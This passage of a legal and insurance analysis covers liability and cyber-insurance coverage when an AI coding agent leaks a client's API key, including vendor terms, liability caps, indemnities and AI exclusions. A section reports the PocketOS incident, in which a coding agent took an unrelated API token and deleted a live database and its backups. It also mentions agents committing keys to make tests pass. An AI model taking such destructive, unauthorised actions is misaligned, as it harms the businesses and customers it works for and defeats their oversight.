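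The client may also have broken the issuer's rules by giving the firm its key. Under OpenAI's business agreement, for example, customers may not "buy, sell, or transfer API keys from, to, or with a third party." The client could argue that it only lent the key to a contractor. If that argument failed, the agreement would no longer protect the client against claims by OpenAI for indirect losses.

Cloud companies forgive some of these bills. Around the start of 2015, the programmer Andrew Hoffman described accidentally publishing his Amazon keys on GitHub. He removed them within about five minutes, but by the next morning thieves had started some 140 servers and run up a bill of $2,375. Amazon dropped the charges after he explained what had happened. Its support staff still consider reducing such bills once a customer has secured the account.

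That is a favor, and the client can't plan on it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises its business customers anything like it. A customer who ignored warnings or has asked before has less reason to expect it.

### What the client can recover from the firm

The firm probably promised to keep the client's key confidential and to work with reasonable care. Publishing the key breaks the confidentiality promise whatever the reason for the mistake, so the client has an easier case in contract than in negligence. But in the standard case the contract caps the firm's liability at $50,000, leaving the client to bear $150,000 of its $200,000 loss.

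Many contracts also exclude "consequential" or "indirect" losses, meaning losses that follow from a breach of contract only because of the claimant's particular circumstances. Lawyers often dispute which losses qualify. In *Silverpop v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), hackers broke into an email marketing company, and a customer claimed for the lost value of its mailing list. A federal appeals court held that this loss was consequential, so the contract excluded it.

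The firm could make the same argument about the $140,000 that the client spent on investigation and notices. The argument would be harder to make about the cloud bill, which is a very direct result of publishing the key. Since the bill alone exceeds $50,000, the client would still collect the full cap. But if the cloud service forgave the bill, the client could claim only the disputed $140,000 and might recover nothing.

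Clients with good lawyers have the contract list the costs of investigating a breach and notifying people as direct losses, and they ask for a separate, higher cap for data breaches. With a breach cap of $150,000, the client in the standard case would bear only $50,000. The client would also want to know whether the firm could pay, because a small firm may not have $150,000 or insurance that covers it.

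### What the firm can recover from the tool vendor

After paying the client $50,000, the firm can try to recover the money from the vendor. For Claude Code, the contract terms depend on how the firm bought it. According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, commercial terms apply to the API and to Team and Enterprise plans, and consumer terms apply to Free, Pro and Max plans. A two-person software business whose programmers each bought a Max plan is on consumer terms, even when they use the agent on a client's systems.

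#### Responsibility for what the agent does

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions," which include software manipulation and interactions with other systems. A commit to a public repository is such an action. The commercial terms have no clause about actions, but they leave the customer to decide whether the agent's output is fit for use and where a person should review it.

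OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a section on "dots and related agentic features." Users must provide suitable oversight and are responsible for the actions these features take and the "content they share on your behalf," which would include a published key. It isn't clear whether the section covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, since Codex has its own section about software licenses. The answer matters little for a business customer, which is already "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" under its main agreement.

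GitHub's terms for individual users, effective 27 April 2026, require users of its Copilot assistant to review, test and validate any output before using it. The terms also let people set up machine accounts for automated tasks, and the owner of such an account is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions." The owner therefore bears the risk when an agent commits code through the account. Users are also responsible for any harm that results from what they post, whether or not they wrote it.

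GitHub's *Customer Terms* direct business customers that bought Copilot before 5 March 2026 to an archived set of terms and later buyers to new ones. Those that buy through Microsoft are covered by Microsoft's agreement instead. ConductAtlas' *Customer Responsibility for All Code* quotes the archived terms, under which customers "retain all responsibility" for their code, including any Copilot suggestions they include in it.

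These clauses are in tension with the Hand test, under which the firm in the standard case was not careless to skip a $4,000 review of every commit. A court could accept that and still hold the firm to its agreement with the vendor, because companies can agree to take on a risk that would be too expensive to prevent.

#### What the vendor promises

A firm that sues a vendor in contract must show that the vendor broke a promise, and vendors make few. Anthropic supplies its services to businesses "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are free of errors, and GitHub does the same for its users. OpenAI, however, warrants to its business customers that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. That could help a firm whose agent opened files that the documentation said it would not open. Such a warranty would not help with a fault like Claude Code's saved approvals,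 because Anthropic documents where the tool saves them.

The firm might have a stronger contract claim if the key leaked through the vendor, as in the Cursor breach. Anthropic must protect customers' inputs and outputs with at least reasonable care, and OpenAI promises to follow its stated security measures. No promise of confidentiality covers the standard case, in which the agent published the key from the firm's side.

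#### How much the vendor pays

Anthropic limits its liability to business customers to the fees they paid in the previous 12 months, whether the claim is for breach of contract, negligence or strict product liability. OpenAI has a 12-month limit too, which ConductAtlas found in the version of its agreement dated 1 January 2026. The agreement's present structure took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's forum.

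Anthropic's consumer terms are harsher. They exclude liability for all damages, including direct losses, and set a fallback limit of six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals in the United States and elsewhere, limit liability to the greater of $100 and 12 months' fees for the service concerned.

| Terms | Date | Most the company pays | Exception for gross negligence | Indemnity for the customer |
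|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 17 June 2025 | 12 months' fees | None stated | Intellectual property only |
| OpenAI, business | 31 May 2025 | 12 months' fees | Yes | Intellectual property only |
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100 | None stated | None |
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100 | None stated | None |
| GitHub, individual | 27 April 2026 | No figure, but excludes indirect losses and lost data | None stated | None |

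Vendors may accept even less liability for new features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower, and OpenAI accepts none. Coding agents change quickly, and a firm that tries new features may be using a beta without having considered how that affects its rights.

For the firm in the standard case, 12 months' fees come to $6,000, and it is unlikely to recover even that much. Anthropic and OpenAI both cap total liability and exclude indirect losses, and a vendor would argue that the $50,000 the firm paid its client is an indirect loss. OpenAI lifts this exclusion if it breaks its promises about security or confidentiality, but the 12-month limit still applies. Anthropic makes no such exception. Both companies also send most disputes with customers to private arbitration, where the cost of a hearing could use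 up much of a $6,000 award. Arbitration also means that few of these clauses will ever come before a judge who publishes an opinion.

### Indemnities that protect the vendor

If somebody sues a business customer claiming that the service or its output infringed a copyright or patent, Anthropic or OpenAI will defend the case and pay the judgment, subject to conditions. The 12-month limits do not apply to these indemnities. But neither company offers an indemnity for security failures, so the firm can't rely on one when its client sues over a leaked key. According to ConductAtlas, the archived Copilot terms extended whatever defense against outside claims a customer's main agreement already contained. They added nothing specific to leaks.

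The customer makes broader promises to the vendor. A business customer of Anthropic must defend and indemnify it against third-party claims related to "Inputs or other data provided by Customer." OpenAI's equivalent clause covers "Customer Content," which also includes the output. Anthropic's consumer terms extend the obligation to nearly any claim connected with the person's use of the service, and GitHub's terms for individual users are similarly broad.

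This could undo the protection the firm negotiated with its client. Suppose the client collects its $50,000 from the firm and then sues the vendor for the remaining $150,000. The firm's files contained the key, so the vendor could describe it as data the firm provided and demand that the firm pay. Indemnities are outside the caps, so the firm would then owe the vendor the $150,000 that its contract protected it from owing the client.

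The firm would have some defenses. Under Anthropic's business terms, the indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of the agreement. California courts also tend to read a general indemnity as excluding the protected company's own active negligence. And the economic loss rule makes the client unlikely to win against the vendor at all.

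However, defending even a hopeless claim costs money. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a subcontractor had to pay a builder's legal costs because it had promised to defend the builder, even though a jury found the subcontractor not negligent. In a bad year, the indemnity in a vendor's terms could cost a firm far more than the cap, though the firm would probably look at the cap first.

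#### Between the vendor and the model provider

A vendor that buys its model from Anthropic or OpenAI on these terms is in the same position as the firm. It gets the model "as is," or with a warranty limited to the documentation, and it has to decide whether the output is suitable. The liability cap is less of an obstacle for the vendor, which may pay the provider millions of dollars a year and can claim up to that amount. The other clauses matter more, because to recover its $6,000 from the provider, the vendor would have to show that the provider broke a promise about the model and that the loss was direct.

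The vendor also has to indemnify the model provider. OpenAI's business customers, for example, indemnify it against claims related to the applications they build with its models, such as a coding agent. If the client sued the model provider over the leak, the provider could pass the claim to the vendor and, in the standard case, would pay nothing itself. The vendor might in turn have an indemnity from the firm.

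### When a court will not enforce a cap

A contract binds only the parties to it. GitHub's terms exclude liability for many losses "to you or any third party," but users who accept those terms can't give up someone else's claim. The client's customers never agreed to the firm's $50,000 cap, so if negligence law lets them sue the firm, the cap does not reduce their $100,000 claim.

A client that agreed to a term limiting liability would have to persuade a court not to enforce it. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a contract cannot exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for willful injury to another person or their property, or for a violation of law, "whether willful or negligent."

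In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that section 1668 bars a company from using a contract to limit the damages it owes for willful injury, even if the contract doesn't rule out all liability. VanLaw made barbecue sauce that New England Country Foods sold to Trader Joe's. New England Country Foods alleged that VanLaw had tried to take over the business by offering Trader Joe's a copy of the sauce. Their contract excluded lost profits and punitive damages. The court added that companies can still limit damages for a simple breach of contract, as long as the breach doesn't also violate an independent duty of the kind that section 1668 protects.

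An accidental leak is not a willful injury, so the main holding does little to help the client. The second part of the decision helps the firm, because the client's claim is probably only in contract, and companies may cap that kind of claim. The client's best chance is the phrase about negligent violations of law. California requires businesses that hold certain personal information about its residents to take reasonable security measures, and the client could argue that the firm broke that law by giving its agent a broad, permanent key to the data. It is uncertain whether a court would set aside the cap for this reason.

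#### Gross negligence

Courts are more willing to set aside a liability cap when the carelessness was extreme. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a release signed in advance generally can't cover gross negligence, which it described as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. The case concerned a child's death at a summer camp, and it is less clear how far the rule extends to a cap in a contract between businesses.

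Georgia has a similar rule, and its courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. Delta Air Lines alleged gross negligence after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Delta canceled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to an amount in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the gross negligence claim continue, noting Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on one computer.

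Her ruling did not decide fault, but the gap between the two sides' figures shows how much can depend on whether negligence counts as "gross." A firm whose agent committed a key once, despite ordinary precautions, was almost certainly not grossly negligent, but a firm might have been if it had already leaked two keys and had switched off its scanner because the alerts were annoying. For a vendor, the nearest equivalent to CrowdStrike's alleged mistake would be releasing an untested update that began uploading customers' secrets.

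OpenAI's business agreement makes this argument simpler, because its liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. A customer of Anthropic would have to rely on the general law, which overrides Anthropic's terms where it is mandatory.

#### England and Germany

English courts have more freedom to reject caps. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that uses its own standard terms to limit its liability to another business must show that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Judges consider the parties' bargaining power and, if the limit is a sum of money, whether the company could have insured against a larger loss.

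In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a software error led a council to overestimate the number of local taxpayers and lose about £1.3 million. ICL had capped its liability at £100,000 but had £50 million of insurance, and the court refused to enforce the cap. But in *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), two experienced companies had negotiated the price and some of the terms of a computer system, and the Court of Appeal upheld a liability limit equal to the price paid. That limit is close to the 12-month formula that AI vendors use.

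German law is stricter. A supplier generally can't use standard terms to limit its liability for gross negligence, even toward another business. If it breaches one of the contract's essential duties through ordinary negligence, it can limit its liability only to the foreseeable loss typical for that kind of contract. A court that finds a clause too broad strikes out the whole clause instead of narrowing it to what the law allows, so a cap that is too broad can leave the supplier's liability uncapped.

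These rules matter most for the contract between the client and the firm. Anthropic's business customers in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area contract with its Irish company under Irish law, with arbitration in Dublin, so a firm in Munich can't assume that German rules would override the vendor's liability cap.

### The standard case with different terms

The table shows who bears the $300,000 if each company pays as much as its contract allows. In the first row the client recovers $50,000 from the firm, and the firm recovers $6,000 of that from the vendor. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

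| Situation | Client | Customers | Firm | Vendor | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both caps apply | $150,000 | $100,000 | $44,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| The firm used a plan with a six-month cap | $150,000 | $100,000 | $47,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| The leak came from a beta feature with a $1,000 cap | $150,000 | $100,000 | $49,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| The cloud service forgives its bill | $90,000 | $100,000 | $44,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
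| A court sets aside the firm's cap | $0 | $100,000 | $194,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| The customers can sue the firm | $150,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $6,000 | $0 |

The vendor never pays more than its annual fee. Its terms affect only how it and the firm split the loss, and on these figures they move at most $5,000. The firm's contract with the client matters much more, because removing the cap in it moves $150,000 to the firm, which may not be able to pay. In the fourth row, the cloud service bears $60,000 at its list price, though the computing power the thief used probably cost it less.

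The customers' position depends on the law and hardly at all on these contracts. If they recovered their $100,000 from the client under section 1798.150 instead of from the firm, the client would bear $250,000, because it would already have recovered the most that the firm's liability cap allows.

### Whether the caps are fair

Vendors have a serious argument against covering the whole expected loss. In the standard case, they would need to charge roughly twice as much, and every customer would pay the higher price, including those whose agents never touch a valuable key. The firm knows who its clients are and what their keys open, so it can keep a hospital's administrator key away from the agent. The vendor can't tell that key from one for an empty test account.

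One mistake by a vendor can also hurt many customers at once, which makes the risk hard to insure. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 customers like this firm and takes in $600 million a year. If a faulty update leaked keys for 1% of them, the total loss would be $300 million, half the vendor's annual revenue. The caps would limit what the vendor owes to $6 million, which an insurer can price much more easily.

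The case is weaker for small buyers, because they can't negotiate. Anthropic can change its commercial terms by posting new ones 30 days ahead, and a firm that objects can only stop using the service. Even the US government got only limited changes from OpenAI. The version of OpenAI's agreement that federal officials approved on 30 April 2026 removed the customer's indemnity but kept the 12-month cap, with added exceptions for matters such as fraud. Removing the indemnity may not reflect hard bargaining, since federal law generally prevents agencies from making open-ended promises to pay.

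A cap tied to fees also has little to do with how much damage a tool can cause. A $20-a-month agent with access to a client's cloud account can publish the same key as an expensive one. The argument about price holds only if those who bear the risk got something in return. The firm got a cheaper tool, and perhaps the client got cheaper maintenance, but the client's customers, who bear a third of the loss, got no discount.

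OpenAI already offers a more generous promise with conditions. Its indemnity for infringing output is exempt from its liability cap, but customers lose it if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A vendor could offer similar cover for leaked keys, up to perhaps ten times the annual fee, to firms that left approvals and secret scanning switched on. In the standard case, that would raise the vendor's maximum payment to $60,000, enough to reimburse the firm's full $50,000 loss.

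## What cyber insurance pays

In the standard case, the firm owes the client $50,000 under their contract and can recover at most $6,000 of it from the vendor. If the firm has insurance, the insurer pays most of the rest. This also protects the client, because a small firm may not have $50,000.

Insurers sell two kinds of cover, often in one policy. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others, and usually its legal fees. Under both, the policyholder pays the first part of any loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit.

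### Three kinds of policy

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which covers claims for injury, damage to tangible property, and a short list of wrongs that American insurers call "personal and advertising injury," including defamation and some invasions of privacy. Standard American policies define tangible property to exclude electronic data, so copying data does not count as property damage.

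Policyholders have instead claimed under the privacy part of general liability policies, with mixed results. In 2014 a New York judge ruled that Sony's insurers did not have to defend it over the PlayStation network hack, because the hackers had published the data and the policy covered only publication by Sony. In 2016 a federal appeals court made Travelers defend Portal Healthcare Solutions after patients found their medical records through Google, because Portal itself had put them online. A firm whose agent uploads customers' records would look more like Portal. But a key contains no private information about anyone, and many general liability policies now exclude the disclosure of confidential information altogether.

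The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023) explained that insurers developed separate cyber policies largely to fill the gaps left by exclusions of this kind. It also warned that the wording of cyber policies varies more than that of older types of insurance. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance covers clients' claims that a technology company did its work badly, whether or not security was involved. A firm that maintains software for others needs this insurance at least as much as cyber cover.

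| Cover | What it pays for | In the standard case |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Claims for injury, damage to tangible property, and some privacy and defamation claims | Probably nothing |
| Technology errors and omissions | Clients' claims over faulty technology work | The client's claim against the firm |
| Cyber liability | Claims over security failures and data breaches | The client's claim against the firm, and any claims by the customers |
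| Cyber first-party | Investigation, notices, data recovery, lost income and sometimes stolen use | Much of the client's own $200,000, if the client has a policy |

### The leak under a real policy

The town council of Barton-upon-Humber, in England, has published its full cyber policy. Coalition (2026), which arranges cover for insurers including Allianz, issued it for the year from June 2025. The council paid £177 plus tax for a limit of £250,000 and a retention of £1,000. A software firm that holds its clients' keys would pay much more. The council did not buy the technology errors-and-omissions cover, but the document includes the wording for it.

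Suppose the firm in the standard case has the same wording with a $10,000 retention. Its cyber liability cover applies to claims over a "security failure" or a "data breach," and the leak fits the definition of "data breach" much better.

#### Was there a security failure?

A failure in the security of the policyholder's computer systems counts as a security failure only if it leads to one of four results: lost or damaged data, malicious code sent to others, a denial-of-service attack, or access or use that the policyholder did not authorize. The policyholder can run these systems itself or have a supplier host them under a written contract.

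The agent had permission to use the firm's systems, and its commit damaged no data on them. The thief later broke into the client's cloud account, which the firm neither runs nor rents. The firm therefore struggles to show that its own systems had a security failure, even after the theft.

An endorsement (an attached amendment) extends the policy's definition to failures of security "caused by any artificial intelligence technology." The insurer therefore cannot refuse a claim merely because software caused the problem. But the endorsement lists the same four results, so it does not help much with a key that the agent simply published.

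#### Was there a data breach?

The definition of a data breach includes any unauthorized disclosure of personal information or of "third party corporate information," meaning non-public information that the policyholder holds for someone else. The agent's disclosure of the client's key could therefore count as a breach as soon as the key was published, even if no one had broken in or stolen it.

Corporate information counts only if both sides signed a written confidentiality agreement or the law requires the policyholder to keep it confidential. If the client emailed the key to the firm before they signed an agreement, the insurer has a reasonable basis for refusing the claim. The thief's copying of the customers' personal data would still be a data breach, but it did not cause the $60,000 cloud bill.

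The disclosure must also be "unauthorised by you." An insurer might argue that the firm authorized the disclosure by allowing its agent to make commits. That argument is stronger if a programmer approved the commit, because "you" includes employees. The firm would reply that someone who approves a commit without noticing the key has not authorized anyone to publish it. The firm should win this point, because courts usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it and firms buy these policies partly to cover staff mistakes.

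#### A claim that rests on a contract

The policy excludes liability under a contract. In California, the client can probably sue the firm only in contract, so this exclusion could remove the main coverage the firm wanted. The firm therefore depends on the policy's exception for promises to keep personal or third-party corporate information confidential or secure. The errors-and-omissions part has its own exception for unintentional breaches of a written contract to provide technology services.

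The insurer ACE American invoked a contract exclusion against Verticomm, an IT company. An intruder got into a client's email in 2021 and diverted large sums, and the client won a judgment of nearly $4 million against Verticomm. ACE asked a federal court in Colorado to excuse it from paying because the policy excluded claims for breach of contract and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Aims to Dodge Judgment in Cybersecurity Breach Suit* (2024). The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit, IT Services Firm Settle Cyber Breach Coverage Case* (2026), so the court will not rule on the exclusion.

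#### Making the claim

The client's written demand for money counts as a claim, and the firm must notify the insurer as soon as practicable after a senior executive learns of it. If the firm admits liability or pays anything before the insurer agrees, it does so at its own cost. The insurer may therefore not reimburse a firm that apologizes to the client and refunds the cloud bill on the first day.

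The firm also needs a policy in force when the client makes the demand, which may be long after the leak. Leaked keys can stay public for a year or more. If the firm cancels its policy before the demand, it has no cover. If it buys a new policy after a senior executive has learned of the leak, that policy excludes claims the executive could have foreseen.

If the policy covers a $50,000 settlement, the firm pays the first $10,000 (the retention) and the insurer pays the other $40,000. Legal fees count toward both the retention and the policy limit. If defending the firm before it settles costs another $15,000, the total is $65,000 and the insurer pays $55,000.

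The client can ask the firm, in their contract, to add the client to the firm's policy as an "additional insured." The policy would then cover the client's liability to others when it arises from the firm's acts. If the customers sued the client for their $100,000, the firm's insurer could pay most of it. The policy would not cover the client's own $200,000.

### A loss without a thief

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, along with backups stored in the same place. The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent found during a routine task that a credential did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS' hosting company,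 Railway. To do so, it searched the code and took an API token from an unrelated file.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes a 30-hour crisis for the company he founded and its customers. Railway later said it had recovered the data, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

Nobody attacked PocketOS, and the token was valid. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, cites this case to argue that cyber policies are written for intrusions and may not pay when a company's own agent causes the damage. That is a fair concern about security-failure cover, but many cyber policies also cover failures that involve no attack. Beazley's *First Party Cyber* (2021), a standard form from one of the largest cyber insurers, pays for data recovery after a "security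 breach or system failure." A form from the insurer Corvus has similar cover for system failures.

Coalition's policy defines a systems failure as an unintentional or unexpected disruption or failure of computer systems, other than one caused by a security failure. The policy then pays to restore data, and it pays for lost income if the interruption lasts more than eight hours. A loss like PocketOS's seems to qualify.

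The insurer would have one good argument left. Coalition's definition leaves out any "design failure or manufacturing defect in third party computer software," and an agent that deletes a live database without asking arguably has a design failure. A policyholder that argues to the vendor that the agent was defective would therefore strengthen its own insurer's case for not paying.

Systems-failure cover pays only for the policyholder's own losses. PocketOS would have needed errors-and-omissions cover if the car rental businesses had sued it over lost bookings.

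In the standard case, the agent's mistake didn't stop or destroy anything, so systems-failure cover doesn't apply. If the firm found the leaked key before any thief did, it would have to replace the key and check whether anyone had used it. Coalition's policy covers the investigation of a "suspected" data breach, which includes that check, but with a $10,000 retention the firm would probably pay the full cost itself.

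### The bill for stolen use

Insurers treat the charges a thief runs up with stolen credentials separately from the other costs of a breach. First-party cover applies to specific losses listed in the policy. If unauthorized use of cloud services is not listed, the policy usually will not pay the policyholder's resulting cloud bill.

Coalition's "service fraud" cover pays when a supplier charges the policyholder for the fraudulent use of software, computing or telephone services. Barton's policy limits this cover to £100,000 of the £250,000. Coalition's sales page, *What is Service Fraud coverage*, gives the example of a criminal who gets into a customer's Amazon account and "runs up a tab."

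Service fraud cover applies only when the supplier charges the policyholder. If the agent leaked a key to the firm's own cloud account and a thief broke in, the firm could use this cover. In the standard case, the cloud service bills the client, so only the client's policy can pay the bill as service fraud. The firm's policy can pay it only as damages the firm owes the client.

The supplier must also charge for the service regularly, at least twice a year. A monthly bill for an AI model meets that test, but a single purchase of prepaid credit might not.

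Coalition describes one such claim by a British nonprofit. A thief had used the nonprofit's accounts to mine cryptocurrency for nearly two months. Coalition compared the bills with normal usage and put the loss at $48,084. The nonprofit had a $25,000 retention, so the insurer owed only about $23,000. Andrew Hoffman's $2,375 Amazon bill would have been far too small for a claim.

Other policies are narrower. Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025) pays up to £50,000 for cryptojacking, which is the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and up to £100,000 for telephone hacking. Beazley's 2021 form also lists cryptojacking and telephone fraud. Using a stolen key to run AI models is neither crime, so wording that names only those two may not cover the resulting bill.

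Insurers call unauthorized use of someone else's AI model "LLMjacking." QBE announced cover for it in North America in July 2025 (QBE, 2025). According to Insurance Business' *QBE North America rolls out AI-specific cyber coverage*, the cover pays increased fees and the cost of retraining a compromised model. In April 2026, the Financial Times presented QBE's wording as a restriction. According to Life Insurance International's summary of the article, a policy with a limit of up to $5 million would pay only around $250,000 for LLMjacking.

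Assured (2026), an insurance broker, defended the insurers, saying that most cyber policies did not expressly cover LLMjacking, so a defined sub-limit made payment more certain. Brokers make money from selling insurance, but the argument is sound for a policy like Sidlesham's. But under wording as broad as Coalition's, LLMjacking would probably already count as service fraud, and a new sub-limit could reduce what the policyholder gets.

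### Exclusions for AI

#### General liability

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

| Form | Policy it amends | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
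|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The exclusions apply to coding agents. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content, and gives code as an example. The forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may therefore apply even when AI was only one of several causes. Gallagher is a broker and benefits when customers worry about their coverage, but American courts often do interpret "arising out of" broadly.

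The exclusions matter when a leak causes physical damage. In the standard case, general liability insurance was unlikely to pay anyway. If the owner of the spoiled food in the earlier warehouse example sued the firm, the firm's general liability insurer might ordinarily pay, but CG 40 47 would give the insurer a reason to refuse. The firm's cyber policy would not pay for the food, because Coalition's wording excludes damage to tangible property.

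#### Errors and omissions

Some insurers want much broader exclusions in professional and management policies. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, which Independent Agent quotes, removes cover when "any person or entity" has developed, deployed or used AI, or is alleged to have done so. Those words could include the thief, so an insurer might rely on the exclusion even if an employee had leaked the key by hand, as long as the thief used AI to exploit it.

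Salangsang cites filings, first reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, in which major insurers asked regulators to approve AI exclusions for errors-and-omissions policies and for policies that protect company directors. For a firm that runs coding agents, such an exclusion in its errors-and-omissions policy would do more damage than the three Verisk forms together, because almost any complaint about the firm's work could involve AI.

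#### Cyber policies

Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing cover applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to an August 2026 Reuters article. Reuters spoke to eight executives at major companies, as well as analysts, and found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were all reviewing their wording because of autonomous agents. The article also appeared in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

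QBE said it would keep paying when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said it was developing new cover. The head of cyber at MSIG's American business said insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks on its own. These companies are trying to sell policies, and their statements don't bind them when a claim arrives. Beazley had also drafted terms to limit some AI claims, but Life Insurance International reported in April that no active policy contained them.

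The law firm Fenwick says insurers more commonly deal with AI through exclusions than through express cover. Fenwick was describing insurance in general, with the Verisk forms as its example, so this doesn't necessarily contradict what Reuters found.

Reuters also reported that parts of the industry were discussing two narrower exclusions for cyber policies. One concerns an agent that acts as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. This could affect coverage for leaks, because an agent that commits a key to make a test pass is doing roughly what its maker designed it to do, even though a data breach follows.

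The other exclusion would apply when one AI model or platform causes losses at many companies at once. Insurers worry about such losses because they could have to pay many claims together. In the earlier example, a faulty update leaked keys at 1,000 of a vendor's 100,000 customers. An insurer that covered all 1,000 firms on the terms of the standard case would owe $40 million. Salangsang reports that an Aon executive told the Financial Times the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from a single AI provider's error.

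### Policies written for AI failures

New exclusions create a market for new cover. Testudo, a specialist, designed a liability policy for companies that use generative AI. It planned to launch at the end of 2025 with backing from the Lloyd's insurance market in London. According to Independent Agent, the policy covers other people's financial losses from mistakes in AI output and unintentional disclosure of protected information in that output. A commit containing a client's key arguably fits both. Testudo said it would not insure companies that sell AI tools or adapt the underlying models, so the firm using Claude Code could buy the policy but the tool's maker could not.

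Many of the other products address different problems. Coverager's *AXA XL launches new cyber insurance coverage* describes an endorsement that includes cover for tampered training data and for using material without permission. Armilla and Munich Re insure against AI models that perform badly or produce made-up facts. Armilla's chief executive told Reuters that cyber policies will pay for some losses that agents cause, and that the harder cases have no conventional attacker. His company sells an alternative to cyber policies, so he has an interest in making this claim, but PocketOS is a real example of a loss with no conventional attacker.

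A broad cyber policy plus errors-and-omissions cover may already be enough for a small software firm, if neither has an AI exclusion. The firm should read the endorsements before buying a third policy.

### When the insurer refuses to pay

Insurers set prices using what applicants tell them about their security, and a policyholder can lose its cover over a wrong answer. In California, an insurer can cancel a policy from its start date over a material false statement, even if the applicant made an honest mistake. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a policy this way after a ransomware attack on the policyholder, an electronics manufacturer called International Control Services. The manufacturer had said that it required multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged that it did so only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy within weeks.

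Honest mistakes carry a smaller penalty under English law. Under Barton's policy, which follows the Insurance Act 2015, the insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premium if the applicant's misstatement was deliberate or reckless. If the misstatement was an honest mistake and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it reduces the claim in proportion. Suppose the firm paid $2,000 but would have paid $2,500 if it had disclosed that nobody scans its agent's commits. The insurer would owe 80% of the claim, or $32,000 instead of $40,000.

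Firms applying for cyber insurance can expect more questions about API keys. The insurer QBE's advice on LLMjacking includes replacing API keys every 30 to 90 days, using separate keys for separate environments, and setting spending limits. Adversa AI, which sells AI security, predicts that insurers will turn such advice into application questions. A firm that says it replaces its keys should make sure that its programmers do so.

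Some policies also exclude losses caused by a failure to maintain security. The best-known dispute involved Cottage Health, a California hospital group that left about 32,500 patients' records accessible on the internet. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, funded a settlement of about $4.1 million and then sued in 2015 to get the money back, relying on an exclusion for failing to follow minimum security practices. A judge dismissed the suit without deciding what the exclusion meant, because the policy required the parties to try mediation first.

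An exclusion like that would badly hurt the firm in the standard case, because the insurer could refuse to pay on the same grounds the client argues, that the firm was careless to give its agent a broad, permanent key. Coalition's wording has no such exclusion, and ordinary carelessness does not void the cover.

### When the insurer sues

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. Insurers have already used this right, called subrogation, to sue technology companies.

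In September 2025, the insurer ACE American sued two suppliers of CoWorx Staffing Services, after paying more than $500,000 under CoWorx's cyber insurance for a ransomware attack in 2024. The suppliers are Congruity 360, which provided the virtual machines that ran CoWorx's web applications, and the security company Trustwave. In its complaint, filed in federal court in New Jersey, ACE accuses both of negligence and breach of contract (National Law Review, 2025). It alleges that Congruity never set up multi-factor authentication, although its contract clearly required it (Bloomberg Government, *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs*, 2025).

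ACE had brought a similar suit in 2021 against Accellion, whose file transfer software had a security flaw. It alleged that Accellion's careless handling of the flaw led to a ransomware attack on a Boston law firm, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Insurance Subrogation Actions Following Ransomware Claims* (2022). That suit is closer to one against the vendor of a coding agent, since the alleged fault involved Accellion's own product.

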